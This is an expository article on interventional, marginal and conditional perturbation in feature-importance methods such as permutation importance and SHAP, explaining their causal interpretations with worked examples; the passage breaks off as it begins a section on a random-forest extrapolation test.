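# Interventional and marginal perturbation of features in post-hoc explanations, and why they assign different importances

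## Background: feature importance, causal models and two meanings of "interventional"

A feature importance is a number that measures how much one input of a machine-learning model matters to its predictions. The quantity behind an input, such as an applicant's income or the day's temperature, is called a *feature*. Analysts want importances mainly for models too complicated to understand by reading them, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. They compute importances after training, without changing the model, so the result is called a *post-hoc explanation*.

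Suppose a bank uses a model to predict an applicant's risk of default from facts such as income and number of open accounts, and a bike-rental firm uses one to forecast the day's rentals from the season, temperature, humidity and wind speed. A refused applicant may want to know which of her details counted against her, and the firm's manager may want to know why Tuesday's forecast was so low.

Many explanation methods work by removing a feature and seeing what happens to the model's output. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 such methods and showed that three choices define each one: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures (such as one prediction or the accuracy over a whole dataset), and how it turns the measurements into a single score per feature.

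The first choice is difficult because most models cannot run without a temperature value. One could retrain the model without the temperature column, but Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that this compares two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on the column. One could also replace the temperature with a fixed neutral value such as zero, or with a random value and average over many draws. With random values, the result depends on the distribution they are drawn from.

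### Shuffling a column: permutation importance

The simplest random value is one taken from another row of the data. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed this in 2001 for random forests, which pool the outputs of many decision trees, and analysts now use it on any kind of model. For the rental firm, an analyst puts the records in a table with one row per day and one column per feature, and scores the trained model on it. The analyst then shuffles the temperature column, so that each day receives another day's temperature while its season, humidity, wind speed and actual rentals stay the same, and scores the model again. A large drop in the score means that the model was relying on temperature.

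For $K$ repeated shuffles, scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* (a chapter in the guide to a popular Python library) defines the importance of feature $j$ as

$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

where $s$ is the model's score on the intact table and $s_{k,j}$ its score after the $k$-th shuffle of column $j$. The guide's own example is a linear model trained on records of diabetes patients. On data kept back from training it scores 0.356, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Thirty shuffles of a blood measurement labelled s5 lower that score by 0.204 on average. For body mass index the loss is 0.176, and for sex 0.056. These numbers describe this particular model. A feature that a bad model neglects could be very important to a good one.

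Fisher and colleagues write the same idea in terms of loss, a measure of error that is small when predictions are good. Take two independent cases, $a$ and $b$. Feed the model the feature of interest, $X_1$, from case $a$ and all the other features, $X_2$, from case $b$, and compare its prediction with the outcome $Y$ of case $b$:

$$e_{\text{switch}} = \mathbb{E}\,L\bigl(f,\,(Y^{(b)}, X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\bigr), \qquad \text{model reliance} = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}}$$

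Here $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the expected loss on unswitched cases. A ratio of 1 means no reliance on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. The difference between the two losses would work as well as the ratio. Breiman used one random shuffle, whereas Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of two different rows, so their result does not depend on a particular shuffle.

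Shuffling the temperature column doesn't change its distribution, because the column still contains the same values. But it removes temperature's association with the season as thoroughly as its association with rentals, so a July day can end up with a January temperature.

### Splitting one prediction: Shapley values

Permutation importance describes accuracy over a dataset, but the refused applicant is asking about one prediction. The usual tool for that is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known form of the method in machine learning.

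Applying it requires a *value function*, $v(S)$, which gives the expected model output when the analyst holds only the features in the set $S$ at their actual values. $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction over all applicants, and $v(S)$ is the applicant's own prediction, $f(x)$, when $S$ contains every feature.

Suppose the bank's model has just two features, and the predicted risk of default is 10% on average and 24% for this applicant. Suppose too that holding only her income fixed gives 16%, and holding only her number of open accounts fixed gives 12%. Income then adds 6 percentage points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second (from 12% to 24%), so its average over the two orders is 9 points. Open accounts add 2 points if they come first and 8 if they come second, which averages to 5. The two averages add up to 14 points, the difference between her predicted risk and the average.

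With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, and the same averaging gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already in place. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. The values always sum to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$, because in any one order the successive additions run without a gap from the average prediction to the actual one. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scheme has this property together with two more: an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes so that its contribution grows or stays the same.

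The dispute is over $v$, because fixing the features in $S$ doesn't determine what values the others should take. *Marginal perturbation*, of which the shuffle is an instance, draws the others from their overall distribution, whatever the values in $S$, while *conditional perturbation* draws them from their distribution among cases that share the applicant's values in $S$. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional rule. Because the exact calculation is difficult, they proposed approximating it with the marginal rule, on the assumption that features are independent. The two rules agree if the features are independent. Season and temperature are not, and for them the rules give different Shapley values. Defining a third rule requires some causal vocabulary.

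### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The noise stands for influences from outside the model. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, sets out the general definition: background variables with a joint probability distribution, observed variables, and a function for each observed variable. For the rental firm, code the season as +1 in the warm half of the year and −1 in the cold half. Part of the model might then run as follows, with invented numbers, in degrees Celsius:

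$$\text{Season} := U_S, \qquad \text{Temperature} := 12 + 8 \times \text{Season} + U_T$$

An equation together with its noise term, here $U_T$ for temperature, is called a *mechanism*. The sign := marks an assignment, and *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) stresses that an assignment, unlike a numerical equality, has a direction. The season and the noise determine the temperature, but heating the city would not change the season. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, here season → temperature.

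The intervention $do(X = x)$ replaces the mechanism of $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe this as a substitution in the model. On the graph, it removes the arrows that point into $X$ and keeps the arrows that leave it. Under $do(\text{Season} = +1)$, the temperature equation still determines the temperature, which has an expected value of 20 degrees. The season equation is likewise unchanged under $do(\text{Temperature} = 20)$, so setting the temperature does not affect the season.

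Setting a variable to a value and observing that value can lead to different expectations about another variable. The standard case has a *confounder*, a third variable that influences both. In a hypothetical city, rain influences both umbrella use and bike rentals. It rains on half of all days, commuters carry umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, and customers rent 400 bikes on a rainy day and 1,000 on a dry one. Umbrellas themselves have no effect on rentals.

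Someone who looks out of the window and sees umbrellas can infer rain with 90% probability, and should expect 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 460 rentals. Someone who hands umbrellas to every commuter in the city learns nothing about the weather. That person should expect 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 700 rentals, the ordinary average. Write $X$ for umbrellas, $Y$ for rentals and $Z$ for rain:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, z]\,P(z \mid x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, z]\,P(z)$$

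The sums differ only in how they weight the confounder. The intervention removes the arrow from rain to umbrellas, so umbrellas are no longer evidence of rain.

The same gap arises between the features of a model. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) drew a graph in which a hidden common cause links one feature to two others, and all three features influence the output. Conditioning on the first feature also shifts the distribution of the other two, so the resulting change in the output is partly due to them.

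The third rule for $v(S)$ uses the do-operator. We draw the features outside $S$ from their distribution after the intervention $do(X_S = x_S)$. To apply this rule, we must also specify what the intervention acts on.

### The feature in the world and the input to the model

A prediction involves two causal systems. One is the world, where season influences temperature, and the other is the model, where input numbers determine a forecast. Janzing and colleagues used separate symbols for the true features of an object and the values that someone plugs into the algorithm. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction, but uses "variable" for the real-world quantity and "feature" for the model's input. From here on, *feature* means the real-world quantity, and *model input* means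 the number that carries its value into the model. The two are ordinarily equal, so the distinction matters only when someone intervenes.

Suppose an analyst wants to know what difference the season makes to the forecast on a January day when the temperature is 4 degrees. She can change the season cell in the data file from −1 to +1 and run the model again. The temperature cell still holds a 4, because changing one cell of the file has no effect on the others. Alternatively, she can ask what the model would forecast if the season itself were different. The season affects the temperature, so the expected temperature would rise from 4 degrees to 20 and the model would receive two changed inputs. Both procedures are interventions in Pearl's sense, the first on a model input and the second on a feature.

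König and colleagues describe a model that uses applicants' zip codes and job experience but not their ethnicity, which is associated with zip code. Overwriting an ethnicity field would not change any prediction. But they note that a real-world quantity can affect the prediction through other quantities downstream of it, even when its own model input has no effect.

So the meaning of "interventional" depends on which of the two systems the intervention acts on. Janzing and colleagues showed that when it acts on the model's inputs, the third rule reduces to marginal sampling. *FADO* (2026), a paper on learning causal explanations, describes the same result in terms of a flat causal graph, in which every feature is a root, so no feature influences another. It adds that the flat graph is generally not the one that produced the data. When the intervention acts on features in the world, the draws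 have to follow the real graph.

### One name for two procedures

The literature uses "interventional" in both senses. In the SHAP software, the explainer for tree models has a setting called "interventional". Its documentation says that this setting handles dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. The setting fills in the missing features from a background dataset that the user supplies, which is marginal perturbation and requires no causal graph. The current default, "auto", selects this procedure whenever there is a background dataset, so a user can get "interventional" values without choosing that setting.

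Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) follow the same usage in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They write the value function as $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(S)]$ and explain that they intervene by breaking the dependence between the features in $S$ and the rest. They call the conditional rule "observational".

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same formula with a different meaning. It does not separate the features in the world from the model's inputs, and it applies the do-operator to the features, so intervening on one feature also affects its descendants in the causal graph. The paper calls its values "causal" because others had already used "interventional" for the version that ignores relationships between features.

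Papers from 2026 have not cleared this up:

- *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) has the heading "Marginal (Interventional) Shapley Values".
- *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the interventional one and leaves it at that.
- Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the label too, although the same survey warns readers against confusing attributions with the effects of causal interventions.
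- *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists "plain" as another synonym. The procedure it describes under that name is slightly different, since it averages each dropped feature over its own separate distribution and so breaks the ties among the dropped features as well.

This confusion affects many published feature importances. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) points out that the most commonly used software packages take the marginal approach.

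| Where the values outside $S$ come from | $v(S)$ | Name from here on | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their overall distribution, whatever the values in $S$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | marginal | "interventional" (SHAP, Chen and colleagues) |
| Cases in which $X_S = x_S$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | conditional | "observational" (Chen and colleagues) |
| A causal model of the features, after setting $X_S$ to $x_S$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | interventional | "causal" (Heskes and colleagues) |

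*Interventional perturbation* will always mean changing a feature within a causal model of the features, so that the change also affects the features downstream. It has two forms. *Value-setting*, shown in the table, replaces the feature's mechanism with a constant. *Mechanism randomisation* redraws the noise in the mechanism, which then produces the new value. "Interventional SHAP" stays in quotation marks because it is the software's name for a marginal method.

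Heskes and colleagues give a small example on which the procedures disagree. Season drives temperature, as in the equations above. The rental firm has trained a model on both columns, but the trained model does not use season. Its forecast is $b$ times the temperature, for some constant $b$. Overwriting the season input or shuffling the whole column therefore changes no forecast. Season has no *direct effect*, meaning an effect through its own model input. Changing the season itself from winter to summer raises the expected temperature by 16 degrees and the expected forecast by $16b$ bikes. This is an *indirect effect*, one that passes through another feature. Both calculations are correct, so they leave open whether season should get any credit for the forecast.

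## Marginal perturbation: randomising model inputs independently

An analyst can compute marginal importances with only a trained model and a table of data. She doesn't need to know whether the season drives the temperature, because the procedure never uses that information. This makes marginal methods easy to apply, but it doesn't show that they measure the right thing. The best-known argument that they do is causal.

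### How the methods build edited rows

Permutation importance replaces one column and keeps all the others. Computing $v(S)$ for a Shapley value works the other way round: we keep the features in $S$ and replace all the rest. Take a Tuesday in January with season −1, a temperature of 4 degrees, 80% humidity and a wind of 20 km/h, and suppose we want $v(\{\text{season, temperature}\})$. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates it like this:

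1. Pick a row from the background data, say a July day with 55% humidity and a wind of 8 km/h.
2. Overwrite that row's season and temperature with Tuesday's −1 and 4 degrees, and leave its humidity and wind alone.
3. Run the model on the mixed row and record the forecast.
4. Do the same with other background rows and average the forecasts.

For $K$ background rows $x^{1}, \dots, x^{K}$ the estimate is

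$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, x^{k}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. If three background days give forecasts of 310, 350 and 390 bikes, the estimate is 350.

The humidity and the wind come from the same July day, so they keep any association with each other and lose only their association with season and temperature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* lists a variant, rather confusingly named "joint-marginal", that draws each replaced feature separately from its own column.

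The next difficulty is the number of sets. Four features have 16 subsets, but 30 features have more than a billion. KernelSHAP therefore samples subsets and finds the Shapley values by regression, choosing the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With four features, a set of one or three features has weight 1/4 and a set of two has weight 1/8. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. The fit must therefore be exact for those two sets, so the values must add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights returns the Shapley values.

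KernelSHAP modifies LIME, a slightly older method that also fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for edited inputs. LIME chooses its weights by rules of thumb and edits inputs more crudely than KernelSHAP does. It removes a word from a text by setting the word's count to zero, and a patch of an image by filling it with an average of neighbouring pixels.

Partial dependence plots, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, use the same edited rows to draw a curve. The analyst writes 4 degrees into every row of the table, runs the model, averages the forecasts and plots the result, then repeats this for 5 degrees and so on. The curve's height at 4 degrees estimates $v(\{\text{temperature}\})$ for a day with that temperature. Zhao and Hastie (2019) recall in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that the method was attractive because, if the model is a sum of one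 term in temperature and another in everything else, the curve reproduces the temperature term up to a constant, which an average over the conditional distribution does not do.

Methods that edit rows in the same way can still disagree because they measure different aspects of the model's behaviour. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a boosted-tree model on 20 random features to predict an unrelated target. With little training data, the model fitted noise. Marginal SHAP values gave the features importance because the model used them to make its predictions, but permutation importance on test data gave them none because they didn't make the predictions any better. Both methods give zero importance to a feature that the model ignores.

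### The argument that inputs cause the output

Lundberg and Lee presented the marginal rule as an approximation to the conditional one. If it is only that, a better estimate of the conditional expectation improves SHAP. Aas, Jullum and Løland offered such estimates in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to discourage this kind of improvement. They argued that the marginal rule was the right one and that defining SHAP by the conditional expectation was wrong.

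Their argument starts from the distinction between true features and model inputs. In an ordinary prediction, each true feature determines its own input, and the inputs together determine the output $Y$, which here is the forecast and not the number of bikes that customers actually rent. Now set the inputs in $S$ to the values $x_S$. This cuts the arrows that run from the true features into those inputs. The remaining inputs still get their values from their own true features, and no arrow runs from one input to another. So their joint distribution $p(x_{\bar S})$ stays as it was, including any dependence among them, and

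$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. A conditional expectation would have $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$ under the integral, which would treat typing a new season into the data file as evidence about the temperature. The derivation's only causal assumption is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any model. Janzing and colleagues can therefore stay agnostic about what causes what in the real world.

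The same formula holds for the features themselves if their causal graph has no arrows between them. The features may still be correlated, as long as hidden common causes produce all of the correlation. Heskes and colleagues proved that their causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones in this case. A marginal importance always describes the effect of the model's inputs, and it also describes the effect of real-world features on the forecast if no feature influences another. In the rental example, season influences temperature, so the marginal importance describes only the effect of the inputs.

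We can still learn something about the world from marginal perturbation when the causal graph has arrows between features. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show *natural direct effects*, which are the effects of changing one feature while every other feature keeps the value it had before the change.

SHAP's developers switched their explainer for tree models to the marginal rule before Janzing and colleagues published their paper. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that much recent methodological work adopts the marginal value function because of its causal interpretation.

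Janzing and colleagues credit a 2016 paper, Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, with already containing all of their ideas, at least implicitly. Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a moving company whose hiring system uses an applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, among other inputs. These two are strongly correlated. The system approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. Randomising lifting ability instead increases the hiring of women by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the decisions about women more than gender does. The difference matters in law because a company accused of discrimination might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

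Datta and colleagues also saw that replacing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. If a system accepts only people who are both old and rich, replacing just the age or just the income of someone young and poor doesn't change the decision, but replacing both can. In a test on 19,537 people from a standard income dataset, no single input influenced the classification for more than half of them. Datta and colleagues therefore replaced whole sets of inputs, drawing the new values jointly, and combined the results with Shapley values. This was already marginal SHAP, apart from the choice of what to measure.

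### An input that copies another

Janzing and colleagues give a simple example in which the marginal and conditional rules disagree. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $X_2$. In the data, $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $X_2$ always equals $X_1$.

| Inputs held at their actual values | $v$ with conditional sampling | $v$ with marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
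| $X_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $X_2$ | $x_1$ | 1/2 |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Only the third row differs. Under conditional sampling, holding $X_2$ at its value leaves just one possible value for $X_1$, so the expected output is already the actual output. Under marginal sampling $X_1$ is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value of $X_2$:

$$\phi_2^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(x_1 - \tfrac12) + (x_1 - x_1)\bigr] = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac14, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{marg}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12) + (x_1 - x_1)\bigr] = 0$$

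When $x_1 = 1$, the gap to share out is 1/2. The conditional rule gives 1/4 to each input, and the marginal rule gives the whole 1/2 to $X_1$.

Conditional sampling gives $X_2$ credit even though the model $f$ never uses it. Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't violate the theorem that Shapley values give nothing to a player who contributes nothing. The theorem concerns the value function $v$, not $f$, and $X_2$ does contribute to the $v$ that conditional sampling produces. They regard this as a serious fault, because we care about whether the model depends on an input.

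That is a good reason if the aim is to find out how the model works. But someone who knows only $X_2$ can predict this model's output without error, and the conditional value of 1/4 reflects that. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the marginal value the natural quantity for debugging a model, and the conditional value the natural quantity for a feature's predictive importance under the observed data. The marginal calculation also has to run the model on off-manifold inputs, here pairs such as (0, 1) that never occur in the data.

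### Tests on linear models

Janzing and colleagues then compared the two rules numerically. For this they needed models whose correct attributions they could write down, and they chose linear ones, $f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$. The gap between one prediction and the average prediction then splits into a separate term for each input:

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \sum_j \alpha_j\bigl(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\bigr)$$

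They took the term $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the ground truth for input $j$.

The first simulation used three dependent features from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with one coefficient fixed at zero, and ran 1,000 times with new random parameters each time. The second was almost the same but used ten features, three of which had zero coefficients. Because the conditional distribution of Gaussian data has an exact formula, the conditional rule didn't suffer from a poor estimate of that distribution.

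For real data they used a public dataset of people's movements recorded by smartphones, with 561 features and 10,299 rows. In each of 1,000 runs they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three. This time they had to estimate the conditional distributions, using a method from Aas, Jullum and Løland that gives more weight to rows similar to the case being explained.

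The marginal values were closer to the ground truth in all three settings. In the Gaussian tests, they were especially precise for inputs with a zero coefficient.

This result is much weaker than it looks, because the tests use the marginal answer as the ground truth. In a linear model, adding input $j$ to any set $S$ changes the marginal $v$ by exactly $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, since all the other terms cancel. The average over orders is therefore the same number, which Lundberg and Lee had already derived for linear models with independent features. So the marginal errors in these tests can only come from sampling. The conditional errors show how much the two rules differ when features depend on each other.

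For two features, the distance has a simple formula. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional Shapley value of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2\bigr)$$

The marginal value is $\beta_1 x_1$, which is 0 if the model ignores the first input ($\beta_1 = 0$). With $\beta_2 = 10$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $x_1 = 1$, the conditional rule gives that same input a value of 4. When features are correlated, the experiments could hardly have favoured the conditional rule, however well it served its own purpose. They illustrate the conceptual argument well, but someone who rejects that argument has no reason to accept the ground truth either.

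The term $x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]$ also explains why two inputs with the same value and the same role in a model can receive different attributions. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs, each of which can be 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If the first input is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%, their attributions are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi had considered this a failure of symmetry, since the model treats both inputs alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the attributions explain a deviation from the average, and a value further from its own average contributes more to that deviation. This seems right, and it applies to both rules, which give the same attributions here because the inputs are independent.

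### When a marginal importance also describes the world

Up to this point the output has been the model's forecast. The manager of the rental firm may be more interested in whether warm weather actually brings in customers. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for partial dependence is identical to Pearl's *back-door adjustment*, which calculates the effect of an intervention on a real outcome from data that nobody intervened in. The umbrella calculation, which weighted rainy and dry days by their ordinary frequency, was an example of it. Partial dependence does the same with the model $g$ in place of the expected outcome and with $C$, all the features outside $S$, in place of rain:

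$$\int g(x_S, x_C)\,dP(x_C)$$

This equals $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where $Y$ is now the real outcome, if the model's output equals the expected outcome given the features, $C$ contains no descendant of $X_S$, and $C$ blocks every path between $X_S$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X_S$. Roughly, those paths represent common causes of $X_S$ and $Y$.

So the partial dependence curve for temperature could show the real effect of temperature on rentals, but only if the model is accurate, temperature does not influence any other column in the table, and the table includes season and whatever else drives both temperature and rentals. The curve for season cannot show the total effect of season, because season affects temperature and the curve would leave out the part of the effect that passes through it.

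Zhao and Hastie try this on house prices and air pollution in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution is not a cause of any other predictor, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these predictors block all the back-door paths. They acknowledge that such assumptions rest on their own judgement. Curves from three different types of model suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 in the dataset's units, at which point prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or some confounding remains.

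Another mistake is to include features that the outcome causes. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. Grades would be very important to such a model, but adding a few points to a student's grade doesn't change how long the student studied. *FADO* includes a simulation in which SHAP's tree explainer assigns high importance to a feature that the outcome causes, although changing that feature would not change the outcome.

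Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when a marginal effect identifies a real cause. For a yes-or-no feature, they set its input to 1 and then to 0 in every row, keep the other inputs as they are, and average the difference between the outputs. This is the difference between two points on a partial dependence plot. They proved that the average is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, given the following assumptions:

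- The data come from a causal graph, and the independences in the data are exactly those that the graph implies.
- The model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features precisely.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is a descendant of the outcome.

The theorem doesn't require the analyst to know how the features influence each other, which is usually the hardest part. But it doesn't account for a cause that raises the outcome in some cases and lowers it in others, so that its average effect can be zero.

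The assumption about unobserved variables is the most likely to fail. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together, so a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will show a marginal effect of ice cream sales. If a direct cause is missing from the table but one of its own causes or effects is present, that feature shows a marginal effect instead, and sometimes other features do too. If the table contains none of the missing cause's own causes or effects, Cheng and colleagues consider a causal interpretation impossible.

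Their simulations used random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables, and logistic regression and random forests as models. When every variable was observed, the features with non-zero effects agreed with the true direct causes close to 100% of the time. When two to six variables were hidden but each had a stand-in, the agreement was 84–99%. When the hidden causes had no stand-ins, it was 80–86% with two of them and 69–74% with six. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The printed formula for agreement has a union of two sets where an intersection was presumably intended. With an intersection, it measures the share of true causes found, so wrongly flagged features would not lower it.

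A further experiment used simulated car insurance claims, in which the direct causes of the claim cost were the damage to the car, the car's value and theft. Logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six largest marginal effects all belonged to direct causes. In the random forest, the severity of the accident ranked fourth, although it is not a direct cause. So two equally accurate models can have different marginal importances, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the importances describe the world.

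### Rozenfeld's case against conditional averaging

Janzing and colleagues defended the marginal rule by showing what it means causally. Rozenfeld analyses the causal meaning of the conditional rule and concludes that the rule is unsound. Some causal versions of the Shapley value add causes before their effects. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated and $X_1$ causes $X_2$, then $X_1$ gets $v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)$ and $X_2$ gets the rest, $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})$, where $v$ is the conditional value function. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$ instead, the roles are reversed. The ordinary conditional Shapley value is the average of these two results.

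In the copy example with $x_1 = 1$, $X_2$ gets 0 if $X_1$ is the cause and 1/2 if $X_2$ is the cause. These average to the 1/4 we found above. Rozenfeld infers that conditional averaging treats every correlation between features as if it were a causal link in each direction. Marginal averaging ignores the unknown links between features and uses only the links from the inputs to the prediction, which we know to exist.

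The algebra is correct, but it depends on letting causes enter first. If we average over both orders as usual, and calculate $v$ with the do-operator, $X_2$ gets 0 under one graph and 1/4 under the other. The average is then 1/8, halfway between the marginal and the conditional value. We can also read conditional values without any causal claim, as the change in our expectation of the output when we learn a feature's value. Rozenfeld's objection applies to people who present conditional values as the causes of a prediction, but much less to people who only want to know which features are informative.

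Rozenfeld welcomes attempts to build causal knowledge into Shapley values, even by assumption. Rozenfeld also concedes that marginal averaging can run a model on impossible combinations, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but treats this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. The problem affects the Shapley values directly, because the model's outputs for such children count as much in the average as any others.

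## Impossible inputs, and conditional sampling as a repair

Shuffling the season column of the rental firm's table creates rows that could hardly occur, such as a summer day with a hard frost. It also cuts the causal link from season to temperature, because the season cell changes while the temperature cell stays the same. These two effects are easy to confuse, but a method can repair one without repairing the other.

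The earlier model uses temperature and ignores season. If an analyst shuffles season only among days with nearly the same temperature, the new rows are realistic, because a 12-degree day can fall in either half of the year. But no forecast changes, so season still gets an importance of zero, although it affects the forecast through temperature. Conversely, an intervention that sets a January day's temperature to 20 degrees follows the causal graph exactly, but it may require a forecast for a winter day warmer than any in the model's training data.

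### What models do where they have no data

A trained model returns a number for any row. Far from the training data, that number depends on how the particular type of model extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. (An expanded version of the paper, with Siyu Zhou as third author, appeared in 2021.)

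An example with a random forest shows what goes wrong. The outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. Both features lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, so the 200 training points cluster along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling $x_2$ scatters the points over the whole square, including areas with little or no training data.

A decision tree predicts by averaging the training outcomes in a *leaf*, a rectangular block of the feature space. Suppose shuffling $x_2$ moves a case from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). There are no training points nearby, so the leaf containing the new point must extend far enough to include some. In some trees it extends up towards (0.9, 0.9), where outcomes are about 0.9, and in others left towards (0.1, 0.1), where they are about 0.1. If half the trees do each, the forest predicts 0.5 when the right answer is still 0.9. The loss rises,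 and the irrelevant $x_2$ receives a positive importance.

Neural networks go wrong in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the same kind of data, and the predictions varied much more from network to network away from the diagonal than near it. This variation also raises the loss after a feature is shuffled.

To measure the effect on rankings, they simulated an outcome with known coefficients:

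$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

In each of 50 simulations, Hooker and Mentch trained a forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows. All ten features were uniform between 0 and 1, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ could depend on each other. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, all three models ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, though all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

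Linear regression escapes because its predictions follow the same straight-line rule everywhere. Under squared loss, the expected permutation importance of feature $j$, summed over the rows, is

$$2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)^2$$

and the other features do not appear in it. The distortion therefore needs both dependent features and a flexible model. More data also helps. In a variant with 100 to 5,000 rows, larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

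### A test for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, turned this explanation into a test for random forests:

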